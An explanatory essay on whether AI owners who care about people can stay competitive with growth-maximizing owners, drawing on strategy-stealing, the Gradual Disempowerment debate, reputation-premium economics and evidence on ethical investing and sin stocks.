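# Can trust, legitimacy and cooperation offset the competitive cost of human-centered values?

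## What does it cost an AI owner to care about people, and what could offset it?

The question of whether human-centered values are competitive concerns a future in which AI systems do most of the work, each system faithfully carries out its owner's wishes, and the owners compete for money, resources and power. Some owners care about other people and accept lower profits to keep them fed and housed, or to avoid business that would hurt someone. Other owners want only to grow. Because small differences in growth compound, the owners who want only growth could end up holding nearly everything, even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. But people may prefer to lend to, work for, buy from and protect an owner they trust, and this may offset some or all of the profit that caring owners give up.

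An *owner*, or principal, is the person, firm or state whose instructions an AI system follows. A system has *intent alignment* when it tries to do what its owner wants, whatever that is. A *benign owner* gives weight to other people's welfare and accepts some loss of growth for it. A *growth maximizer* values only the growth of its own resources and power. A benign owner's *values cost* is the yearly growth it gives up because of its values. An owner's *trust premium* is the yearly growth it gains because others trust it or accept it as legitimate. A *counterparty* is anyone on the other side of a deal, such as a lender, customer, supplier, worker, state or another AI agent.

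Business writers have begun to describe what an extreme growth maximizer might look like. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, warns of "algorithmic corporations" in which automated systems replace people, exploit labor, manipulate prices and put shareholder value first. Davis thinks governments have the tools to prevent this if they choose to use them. In this scenario, the software does what the shareholders want, so any harm comes from their aims rather than from a malfunction.

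### Copying a rival's strategy

A standard argument, called the strategy-stealing argument, holds that good values should not be a competitive disadvantage. The name comes from a mathematical proof about games like tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. In such a game, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could steal it by making any opening move and then following the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

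*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that its holder can later use it for any purpose. If the assumption holds for AI owners, a benign owner's AI can build the same factories, do the same research and drive the same bargains as the maximizer's AI. The owners differ only at the end, when one spends the proceeds on people. An owner who starts with a tenth of the world's resources can then expect to keep about a tenth.

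Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, commented on the post that "assumption" was a misleading word, because Christiano seemed to be proposing that people work to make it true. Christiano answered that he had meant a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal should have its own name. Wei Dai also pointed out that keeping one's share of influence is a weaker result than getting a good outcome, and that people (himself included) tended to confuse the two.

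The post lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Two of them bear directly on owners whose AI systems already obey them.

One disadvantage comes from other preferences. People want things besides influence over the distant future, and they use resources on those things now. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI makes up 1% of the world and humans 99%, but the AI puts all its resources into gaining influence while the humans put in a tenth of theirs. The AI ends up with around 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Scruples about how to acquire resources also count as other preferences. An owner who refuses to deceive customers cannot copy a strategy that consists of deceiving them, however capable its AI is.

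Christiano regarded a gap in long-term concern as a one-time advantage for the side that cares more about the future, one that leaves the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing in place. A majority might even recover some of the loss, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this too glib, since even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of what the future might have held. Both can be right, because a single tenfold loss of share is a disaster by most standards but still differs from a loss that repeats every year until nothing remains. The loss from having scruples looks more like the repeating kind, because new chances to profit from harm keep turning up.

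The other relevant failure is in short-term coordination. An owner copies alone, and copying works best when there are only two sides. With many owners, a few who join forces can outbid or rob one who stands apart, even if none of them is stronger than that owner. Benign owners are at a disadvantage if growth maximizers find it easier to strike quick bargains with each other, for example to divide up assets that a scrupulous owner would refuse to touch. The opposite may also happen, since well-meaning owners can form coalitions too.

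### The cost of aligning an AI and the cost of the values

Discussions of AI competition often confuse two costs that have different remedies. The first, which researchers call an alignment tax, is the time and money a developer may have to spend to make an AI system follow instructions reliably. A reckless rival skips that work. Better engineering can shrink this cost, perhaps to nothing. The second, the values cost, comes from what the owner wants, and it remains even when the engineering is perfect. If the owner's instructions include "do not lie" or "keep these people safe", a flawlessly obedient system will forgo whatever lying or neglect would have earned.

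In a small model from an online exchange about AI competition, the disadvantage of caring about people depends on whether alignment is solved. Company A wants only for AI systems descended from its own to hold power, while Company B wants its human members to stay in charge. B's lead over A is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and whoever is ahead takes everything. If alignment is solved and adds no delay, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does, and B wins almost half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B spends an extra month on safety work that succeeds half the time. B then wins only if it starts more than a month ahead, which has a 2/6 chance, and the safety work succeeds. Its chance of winning falls to 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six, about a third of what it was.

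That entire drop is alignment tax. If every AI system obeys its owner, as this inquiry assumes, the drop disappears. Any handicap B still has must come from what its members want to consume, whom they want to protect, and which methods they refuse to use.

The hardest competitor for such a company is one that wants growth for its own sake, which writers on the far future sometimes call a "locust". The standard comparison is with a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker gathers resources in order to use them, so if a race with a benign owner is burning up resources, both sides gain from an agreement to slow down. The locust values only growth. It would burn a whole galaxy's worth of material to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner, and an agreement to slow down would only give it less of what it values.

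It is fair to object that the locust is a hand-picked example. The claim that no conceivable set of values could ever outgrow one's own is so strong that a counterexample is unsurprising. Nearly all actual owners want money for something, and a rival may also have scruples or dependents. But a weaker worry remains. Among ordinary owners, those who consume less and refuse less will reinvest more, and over time they will make up a larger share of the total. Competition can therefore push a population of owners toward the locust's behavior even if none of them started out as one.

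### A tiny fraction, or the whole company?

Whether any of this matters depends on how large a competitive disadvantage human-centered values create for an AI owner. Much of the debate about this has centered on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its civilization step by step, without an AI revolt or a sudden jump in capability.

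Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today in large part because they cannot run without them. Around 60% of US GDP pays for labor and around 70% is consumer spending, so firms make their money mostly by employing people and selling to them. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have less practical reason to serve them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, praises a parallel point about culture, that societies have so far had to keep to customs that left people alive and productive, but will no longer have to once AI makes human labor obsolete.

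A mill owner who made sure the workers ate recovered part of the expense through their output. When people no longer produce anything the owner needs, the same spending brings no such return, so the owner bears the full cost.

Kulveit and colleagues then describe how competition would push companies to replace people with AI. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would make slower and worse decisions than those that hand authority to AI systems. Firms can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors have reason to move capital to firms that rely on AI. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions also raise the cost of employing people but not of running AI systems. Decision-makers who resist the pressure eventually lose their positions to those who give in. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning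 individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich in absolute terms but their share of economic influence shrinks. In the worse one, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Critics in the online discussion of the paper accepted that most people might lose their jobs but denied that the paper's other conclusions follow. They argued that if humans own the capital and their AI systems represent them faithfully, those systems will seek profit and power as hard as anybody else's. The owners need only set aside a tiny fraction of their resources to keep humans alive, and retain the final say over how the wealth is used. One critic noted that feeding everyone on Earth currently costs around 1% of world output, a share that would fall as AI enlarged the economy.

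A commenter replied that food is a minimal standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take closer to 100% of today's output. The same commenter compared two firms that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. The first employs one human for $5,000 and five AI workers for another $5,000 in total. The second employs ten AI workers. The commenter argued that an investor will fund the second firm because it gets ten workers for the price of six. That firm will then cut its prices, take the customers and reinvest until the first goes bankrupt, even if the AI is obedient.

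This is a persuasive argument about jobs but a much weaker one against benign ownership. A benign owner can run the all-AI firm, undercut everyone, and then give part of the profit to people who no longer work. The example covers only one way of caring about people, keeping them on the payroll, which is an expensive way to do it. The commenter also made a better version of the argument, about nations instead of firms. A nation that spends heavily on a basic income for its citizens may lose ground to one that spends everything on power. In that case the transfer itself is the disadvantage, and reorganizing the firm doesn't remove it.

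The two sides also had different kinds of cost in mind, and simple arithmetic shows how much they differ. Suppose an owner's wealth earns a steady return, and a rival earns the same return and reinvests all of it.

Suppose the owner promises people a fixed standard of living. As the owner's income grows, the bill takes a smaller share of it each year. If the bill takes a share b of first-year income, the owner's wealth settles at 1 − b of the rival's in the long run. A bill that takes 1% of first-year income leaves the owner at 99% of the rival's wealth, and one that takes 60% leaves the owner at 40%. This is the one-time loss that the critics expect. It is also why the transition matters so much, because an owner who has already grown rich on AI can easily afford a promise that would cripple one who has not.

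Suppose instead that the owner promises people a constant share, s, of its income, so that they gain as the economy grows. The owner then keeps falling further behind its rival for as long as the rival grows. When the rival has grown by a factor of G, the owner's size relative to the rival has been multiplied by G^−s. If the two start at the same size, a 1% share leaves the owner at 93% of the rival's size after thousandfold growth, and a 10% share leaves it at 50%. After millionfold growth, the 10% share leaves it at 25%.

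So the values cost is small if benign owners want little for people and can pay for it late, but large if they want people to share fully in the growth or must pay before it comes. One of the critics described much the same split over alignment, where the other side expected a perpetual tax and he expected a one-time tax.

Human ownership also might not last. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, grants in an interview with Robert Wiblin that keeping humans alive may cost very little and that property rights may survive, but he says neither is certain. He imagines a small number of remaining humans who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but produce nothing and decide nothing. He compares them to kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads. His example shifts the question from what people cost to who has a reason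 to keep honoring their claims. A benign owner that is shrinking relative to its rivals could benefit a good deal if others had a reason to honor its claims.

### Putting the premium into the account

Markets reward some kinds of goodness. Firms serve the preferences of anyone who can pay, and because a contract cannot cover every situation, a counterparty may pay extra for a partner who will not exploit the gaps. A trusted owner might borrow at lower rates, keep better workers, or have a state's support when a rival tries to seize its assets. The trust premium includes all of these benefits, measured as additional growth per year.

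Write *c* for the benign owner's values cost and *p* for its trust premium. The growth maximizer may earn a premium too, and *p'* stands for that. Earning it costs something, because the maximizer must either deal honestly when cheating would pay or put effort into pretending. Call this the *imitation cost*, *c'*. All four are yearly rates of growth. If both owners would otherwise grow at the same speed, that common speed cancels out, and over T years the benign owner's wealth relative to the maximizer's changes by the factor

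exp([(p − c) − (p' − c')]T)

where exp is the exponential function that describes continuous compounding, and one percentage point counts as 0.01. A factor of 1 means that the two keep their starting proportions. Below 1 the benign owner loses ground, and above 1 it gains. The formula treats the values cost as a constant drag on growth. A one-time loss, such as the fixed promise above, belongs in the starting proportions instead.

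If neither owner earns a trust premium, there is no imitation cost, and the values cost is 1 point a year, the factor after a century is exp(−1), or 0.37. If the two owners started with equal wealth, the benign owner would then hold 27% of their combined wealth and the maximizer 73%. The next cases give the benign owner a trust premium of 3 points a year, for a net gain of 2, and vary what the maximizer can do. The figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured these rates for owners of advanced AI.

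| Maximizer's situation | p' | c' | Maximizer's net gain | Factor after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets most of the premium cheaply | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| Gets a third of the premium cheaply | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Gets the full premium at full cost | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the top row, the benign owner's reputation brings in three times what its values cost. It still loses a quarter of its relative position, because the maximizer gets five-sixths of the same premium at a fifth of the cost. In the middle row, the benign owner behaves and earns exactly as before, but its relative wealth more than triples, only because the maximizer finds trust harder to get. In the bottom row, the maximizer fully imitates the benign owner, bearing the same cost and earning the same premium, so neither gains on the other. Both may treat counterparties equally well, at least as long as good treatment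 earns the premium.

The benign owner gains ground when its lead in premium, p − p', exceeds its extra cost, c − c'. The extra cost is 0.8 points in both the top and middle rows, while the lead is 0.5 points in the top row and 2 in the middle. A premium helps a benign owner only to the extent that a growth maximizer cannot get it as cheaply. If lenders and customers came to value trustworthiness so much that both owners earned ten more points a year, every factor in the table would stay the same.

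The length of the contest matters as much as the gap. At the middle row's advantage of 1.2 points a year, the benign owner would double its relative wealth in about 58 years. At the top row's disadvantage of 0.3 points, it would lose half in about 231 years. AI could shorten these periods. If growth ran ten times faster and all four rates rose tenfold with it, the changes the table shows over a century would take a decade. A benign owner counting on outlasting its rival would then have much less time for the rival's pretense to be exposed.

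A study which finds that trusted firms borrow more cheaply or keep their customers longer is therefore evidence only about p. To learn whether benign owners would remain competitive, we would also need to know how much of the same advantage goes to firms that behave well only when watched, and how much that pretense costs them.

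## Why would anyone pay more to deal with a trusted party?

People pay more to deal with a trusted party when the other side could profit by cheating them and they couldn't easily prevent it. A lender can't watch everything a borrower does, and a court can't enforce a promise that nobody wrote down. The premium depends on how much a cheat would gain and how soon anyone would notice. Economists have calculated this premium for simple markets, and have also found that competition tends to use it up before an honest seller can spend it on anything else.

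### One deal and many deals

Suppose two owners can each deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other owner does, each gets more by cheating, 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two owners who meet only once will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been honest.

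Obedient AI systems do not solve this problem, because each will cheat on its owner's behalf. Even agents that want nearly the same thing may fail to cooperate. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* gives an example in which two agents each supply part of a service and care mainly about its overall quality. Each gets a payoff of 111 if both do their best, but either can get 112 by doing slightly worse than the other. They keep lowering their quality in response to each other until both supply the worst quality and get 11.

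Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose the owners expect to deal again and again, and each follows a simple rule: be honest until the other cheats, then cheat forever. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of one unit received in the next round. An owner who stays honest gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and one who cheats now gets

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty yields at least as much as cheating when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. In general, the threshold is the one-time gain from cheating divided by the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff after trust collapses.

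A threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet. If the owners deal once a year and can earn 10% on their money elsewhere, δ is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Even if the relationship might end each year for outside reasons, honesty still pays until the chance of that exceeds 45%. Slow detection also does little harm. A cheat who goes unnoticed for n rounds collects 5 each round, so honesty pays only if δⁿ is at least 0.5. At 10% a year, cheating would have to stay hidden for eight years before it paid.

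These numbers overstate the benefit of honesty, because the victim here loses a lot and retaliates forever. In real markets the victim is often one customer among thousands, so deterring cheating depends on whether the others hear about it. Conitzer describes work with Catherine Moon in which news of cheating takes time to travel through a network. In experiments on random networks, they found a sharp transition between complete cooperation and complete defection, so a modest change in patience or in the benefits of cooperation can switch a whole community from one to the other.

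The threat of losing future business also fails if everyone knows when the last deal will be. Nothing deters cheating in that deal, so nobody trusts anybody in it. The deal before it then has no future business to protect either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this collapse, but people seem to behave worse near the end. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than they did on average over their time on the site.

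An owner who is about to outgrow everyone else is approaching a last round too. Once it no longer needs lenders, suppliers or allies, it loses nothing when they refuse to deal with it. If they can foresee this, they have reason to stop trusting the owner well before it happens, unless they believe it keeps promises for some reason besides future business. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) point out in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* that a departing firm still has something to lose in its final deal if it can sell its good name to a successor. This is only a partial remedy, because the prospect of that sale would not restrain an owner who expects to need nobody's money.

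### A price that makes honesty pay

Most buyers choose a seller, pay, and find out the quality afterwards. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep promises that no court enforces. They assumed that managers value only wealth, not honesty, and that buyers freely tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

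Even the threat of losing customers fails when competition has pushed the price of good quality down to the cost of making it. An honest firm then earns nothing extra from future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. It can profit by selling poor goods once at the price of good ones and then closing down. Buyers who understand this won't pay for good quality, so no firm produces it.

To prevent that, buyers have to pay more than good quality costs to produce, so that an honest firm has a stream of earnings worth protecting. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to protection money. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

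Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the payment must be. Each seller in his model makes one unit per period, and buyers judge a seller by the quality of its previous unit. A unit of good quality q costs c(q) to produce, and a unit of the lowest legal quality, q₀, costs c(q₀). (These production costs are separate from the values cost *c*.) The interest rate over the time buyers need to detect cheating is r.

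A seller with a good name can cheat once, keep the price minus c(q₀), and leave the market. Or it can stay honest and earn the price minus c(q) in this period and every later one, which is worth (1 + r)/r times that margin today. Staying honest is at least as profitable if

price ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

New competitors keep the price from going any higher. Buyers have no reason to trust a newcomer, so it must sell its first good unit at the price of a poor one and take a loss of c(q) − c(q₀). If later margins more than repaid this loss, more sellers would enter. The price therefore settles at

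price = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

Suppose good quality costs 100 to produce, the poorest costs 80, the interest rate is 10% a year, and buyers need a year to find out what they bought. The price is 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 102. A seller who cheats makes 102 − 80 = 22 once, while an honest seller makes 2 now and 2 every year after, which is also worth 22 today. The premium of 2 is therefore just enough to keep the seller honest.

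If buyers need only a week, the same calculation with a week's interest gives a premium of about 0.04. The next table gives the premium for several detection times, at returns like today's and at those a very fast AI economy might offer.

| Time to detect cheating | Premium if money earns 10% a year | Premium if money earns 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| One month | 0.16 | 1.2 |
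| One year | 2 | 20 |
| Five years | 12 | 620 |

Faster growth raises the premium, because an owner who can double their money in a year cares less about next year's customers, while faster detection lowers it. In a second version of the model, where sellers also choose how much to produce, Shapiro found that only the ratio of the interest rate to the speed of learning matters. So if AI sped up growth and detection by the same factor, the premium would not change. If inspection by AI systems sped up more than growth did, trusted sellers would earn a smaller premium on each sale.

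The market in the bottom right figure would not exist, because nobody would pay 720 for something that costs 100 when a poor version costs 80. Klein and Leffler note that buyers settle for poor quality whenever the premium exceeds what good quality is worth to them. Buyers accept a larger premium when much is at stake. In the late 1970s, generic brands had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin, which Klein and Leffler take as a sign that parents were paying for assurance. Parents may also have felt bad about buying the cheap kind.

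Buyers may never notice some faults, such as those in safety features, which Shapiro mentions and which a buyer may never need to test. If buyers notice poor quality only one time in five, the yearly premium in the example rises from 2 to 10. Minimum standards lower the premium. If a new law raises the cost of the poorest legal product from 80 to 90, cheating saves less and the premium falls from 2 to 1. Established sellers then lose money, because their reputations earn half as much as before. A benign owner who campaigns for strict rules would be reducing its own premium, but the same rules would stop its rivals from doing some of the profitable things it refuses to do.

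In some markets, though, no premium is enough to keep sellers honest. A higher price makes honesty more rewarding, but it also tempts a cheat to sell as much as possible before buyers notice. Klein and Leffler calculate that at 5% interest, a premium can prevent cheating as long as a cheat would not expand its output by more than 20 times. Most factories could not expand nearly that much, but money can be printed at almost no cost, which is one reason governments usually supply it. AI services may fall in between, since a seller can copy software for almost nothing but needs computing power to run the copies.

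### Why competition takes the surplus away

The seller who charges 102 for something that costs 100 has no spare money for good causes, because the extra 2 a year is the return on an earlier loss. In its first year it charged only 80, losing 20, and 2 a year is a 10% return on that 20. It could have earned as much by spending the 20 on a machine. In Shapiro's (1983) *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, the published version of the model, the premium both discourages sellers from cutting quality and repays what they invested in a good name.

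Klein and Leffler reach the same result with a different argument. In their account, the premium attracts new firms, but these firms cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers would take a low price as a sign of low quality. Instead, they compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, an expensive sign, or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. A firm that cheats loses this whole investment. Firms keep investing until the premium gives them only a normal return on what they spend.

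Now suppose a benign owner spends 1 per unit on people who have no part in the deal. Rivals who spend nothing on them keep the price at 102, so the benign owner earns 1 a year on its investment of 20, and its return falls from 10% to 5%. The price still compensates the owner for the full cost of good quality, but not for the extra 1. In this model, generosity to outsiders puts an owner at a disadvantage, but refusing to cheat customers does not.

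Generosity can even make promises less believable. Honest trade is now worth 11 to this owner instead of 22, but it would still make 22 if it dropped the generosity and cheated. A buyer who looks only at incentives would therefore trust the owner less than its selfish rival. To keep that buyer's trust, the owner has to show that something other than money keeps it honest.

Shapiro warns that a firm's rate of return will look too high if accountants leave reputation out of its assets. A firm with machines worth 20, a reputation that cost 20, and yearly earnings of 4 appears to earn a 20% return but really earns 10%. We would therefore expect trusted firms to have higher profits even if trust gave them no lasting advantage over anyone willing to make the same investment.

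Klein and Leffler expect buyers to trust a firm at a smaller premium if it has other things to lose by cheating. A firm whose factory is useless to other buyers loses the factory's value if it drives customers away. A firm that sells many products can lose sales of all of them if customers who catch it cheating on one stop buying the rest. This favors large owners with a lot of specialized equipment, whatever their values.

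### When trusted owners can keep a surplus

The surplus disappears because anyone can buy a reputation for the same 20. But if trusted sellers are scarce, buyers may bid the price above the level needed to keep sellers honest. Suppose the price reaches 110. Of the margin, 2 pays for the reputation and the other 8 is surplus. An owner can then easily afford to spend 1 per unit on outsiders.

Shapiro emphasizes that a good reputation does not keep competitors out in his model, but he allows that it might in others, where the first firm to win trust gains a lasting lead. A license, a patent or a shortage of some essential input could also keep competitors out. Firms sometimes restrict competition on purpose to protect quality. Klein and Leffler suggest that the brewer Coors, whose unpasteurized beer had to stay cold, gave wholesalers exclusive territories and controlled retail prices so that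 wholesalers and retailers would earn enough to keep the beer refrigerated.

But a growth maximizer inside the barrier gets the same surplus, so a benign owner still needs something that its rival lacks.

Good character might earn an owner a premium that competition doesn't erode. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes two things economists mean by reputation: what buyers have learned about a fixed trait, such as a chef's talent, and what they expect a seller to do because cheating would lose it business. Any owner who wants repeat customers can have the second kind, so competition will erode the premium it earns. But owners who would keep their word even when cheating was profitable may stay rare, and if they do and buyers can recognize them, they can earn extra for the same reason a gifted chef does.

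Our example gives a rough limit on how much trust can offset. If buyers know from the start that an owner will never cheat them, it can skip the first-year loss of 20 and sell at just under 102, undercutting every seller who needs the full premium to stay honest. It can then spend its profit of almost 2 per unit on people without falling behind. If its values cost more than 2 per unit, it falls behind despite being trusted. And if buyers can catch a cheat within a week, its rivals need a premium of only 0.04 to stay honest, which leaves the trusted owner almost nothing to spend. So a good character that rivals cannot fake is most valuable where bad conduct would take years to discover.

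### Partners who have already invested

In the examples so far, the buyer could always get a poor version of the product at a fair price. But sometimes distrust prevents a deal altogether. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis give the example of a company that wants advice but cannot tell whether its consultants are working hard. It may hire nobody, although both sides would have gained from a deal. Trust makes such deals possible, and the gain can be far larger than a price premium of a few percent.

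Distrust does the most damage when one partner has to invest first. Once that partner has made an investment that has little use elsewhere, the other can demand better terms. Economists call this *hold-up*.

Klein and colleagues use a printing press to illustrate the risk of dealing with an untrustworthy party. The owner of a press agrees to install it for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 a day for the machine and $1,500 to run it. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The owner will accept because the alternatives are worse, losing nearly $2,000 a day compared with the original agreement. If there were no second publisher, the owner could only move the press to a use worth $1,000 a day, so the first publisher could push the rent down to about $2,500,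 enough to cover the running cost and match that $1,000.

The press owner can also take advantage of the newspaper. If the newspaper has no other press at hand and cannot miss an edition, the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. A contract offers limited protection because a lawsuit takes longer than a news cycle. Both sides can foresee this, so they may keep spare equipment they would not otherwise need, choose less specialized machines, or never make the deal.

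General Motors and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, are the best-known case in Klein and colleagues. In 1919 they signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6%. The exclusive terms protected Fisher, which had to invest in special stamping machines. Then demand for closed cars soared. General Motors thought it was paying too much, and Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. By 1926 General Motors had bought the rest of Fisher. It had held 60% of the shares since 1919, but Klein and colleagues believe that the Fisher brothers kept control. If so, even a careful contract and a majority stake were a poor substitute for trust.

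The printing press example also shows roughly how much being trusted could be worth. Suppose the service is worth $6,500 a day to any publisher. A publisher the press owner trusts pays $5,500 and gains $1,000 a day, while one nobody trusts gets no press and gains nothing. That advantage is much larger than Shapiro's 2%, and the trusted publisher could spend a good part of it on people and still earn more than the untrusted one.

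Two things can reduce the trusted publisher's advantage. If several publishers are equally trusted and want the same press, they will bid up the rent, and most of the $1,000 will go to the press owner. The distrusted publisher can also buy its own press. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not. If owning and managing a press costs the distrusted publisher $400 a day more than renting one, it still gains $600, and the trusted publisher's advantage shrinks to $400.

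That $400 may matter a great deal for AI owners. Large firms have always been hard to run, which is one reason they buy so much from others and need others to trust them. If a growth maximizer can staff every stage of production with obedient AI systems at little extra cost, it can do in-house what it would otherwise have to buy from others, and few partners will be able to punish it for being untrustworthy. It will still need partners for whatever it cannot build or buy outright, such as land, legal permission, or a scarce material that someone else controls.

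## Do well-behaved owners get cheaper capital?

An owner that wants to grow faster than its profits allow has to raise money from outsiders, by borrowing or selling shares. The yearly return those outsiders demand is the owner's *cost of capital*. If a benign owner can raise money at 5% while a growth maximizer has to pay 6%, the benign owner saves one cent a year on every dollar it raises.

A well-behaved owner might pay less for capital, for two reasons. Some investors may like what the owner does and accept a lower return to take part in it. Others may care only about money but think the owner is less likely to go bankrupt, lose a big lawsuit or refuse to pay.

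When well-behaved owners get cheaper capital because they are less risky, the lender gives up no expected return. Suppose a lender wants to earn 5% after losses and recovers 40% of what it is owed when a borrower defaults. It has to charge 5.6% if the chance of default is 1% a year, and 6.9% if the chance is 3%. The safer borrower saves 1.3 percentage points, and the lender earns 5% on average from both. But a growth maximizer that always repays because it wants to borrow again gets the lower rate too.

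When owners get cheaper capital because investors share their values, the investors pay for the discount by accepting lower returns. If investors with a fifth of all wealth earn one percentage point a year less than everyone else, and everyone reinvests all their returns, those investors' share of wealth falls to 8% after a century. They can therefore subsidize well-behaved owners for a while, but the subsidy shrinks along with their share of wealth.

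### Why other buyers undo a boycott

Investors who sell shares in a company they dislike take no money away from it, because the company collected that money when it issued the shares. The sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price, so that the next issue raises less. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, point out that the price has to fall only far enough to attract other buyers. Because the shares of "clean" and "dirty" companies rise and fall together so closely, a very small drop is enough.

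A simple model of investors who weigh return against risk shows how little. Let *m* be the extra return that investors expect from shares over a safe deposit, *D* the dirty companies' share of the market, *ρ* the correlation between clean and dirty returns, and *f* the share of wealth whose holders refuse dirty shares. The remaining investors have to hold all the dirty shares, which is more than they would choose, so they demand an additional return of

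m × D × (1 − ρ²) × f/(1 − f).

If the returns on clean and dirty shares were perfectly correlated, ρ would be 1 and the additional return would be zero, because a dirty share would be a perfect substitute for a clean one. The next table uses m = 6 points, D = 0.25 and ρ = 0.93.

| Share of wealth that refuses dirty shares | Additional return on dirty shares, points a year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 |
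| 20% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 1.8 |

About 83% of all wealth would have to join the boycott to impose a penalty of one percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen reach similar results with their own formula. They estimate that ethical investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They think ethical investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Using an ethical investing trade group's much larger count of ethical money raises the estimate to only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*.

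Berk and van Binsbergen also checked this against actual prices and found that joining or leaving the index behind the world's largest social index fund had little effect on a company's share price. They recommend that ethical investors instead buy enough shares to influence management, or directly fund projects that ordinary investors would turn down.

### The price of making cigarettes

The best-known evidence that a bad reputation raises a company's cost of capital comes from "sin" stocks. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared US alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar companies from 1965 to 2006. An investor who bought the sin stocks and bet against the similar ones would have earned 26 basis points a month (about 3.1% a year), after allowing for four factors that commonly explain share returns. A second method, which compared companies of similar size,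 valuation and past returns, gave 29 basis points a month (about 3.5% a year). In Canada and seven large European markets the gap was about 2.5% a year, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

Investors also paid 15–20% less for a sin company than for a comparable one. A company that will pay out $10 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who want 10%, and $83 to investors who want 12%. A discount of that size therefore means a cost of capital about two percentage points higher, as Hong and Kacperczyk also calculate.

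Hong and Kacperczyk believe that much of the gap comes from investors who have to answer to the public. Institutions held about 23% of a typical sin company's shares, compared with 28% for similar companies. Pension funds and universities stayed away, while mutual funds and independent advisers, who could profit from a low price, held as much as usual. Sin companies also relied more on debt. Hong and Kacperczyk think this is because outsiders cannot easily see who lends to a company, so borrowing let the companies avoid some of the disapproval.

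Part of the gap may reflect real risk. Until the tobacco companies settled with US state governments in 1997, lawsuits threatened to ruin them, and the investors who held on did better than they could have expected. Without tobacco, the gap falls to 2.5% a year. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017) argued in *Sin Stocks Revisited* that the rest disappears once you account for how profitable these companies were and how cautiously they invested. But Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) repeated the original study with newer data in *Shunned Stocks and Market States* and reported that the gap did not fade the way such patterns usually do.

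The estimate is also far larger than the simple model predicts. About 12% of professionally managed money followed some ethical rule in 2001. If sin companies make up 2% of the market and have a correlation of 0.6 with the rest, the formula gives an additional return of 0.01 percentage points, less than 1/200 of what Hong and Kacperczyk found. They explain the gap by saying that too few investors are free to buy the neglected shares, but most of it may have little to do with disapproval. The boycott of companies in apartheid South Africa, which they mention as an earlier test, had little visible effect on share prices.

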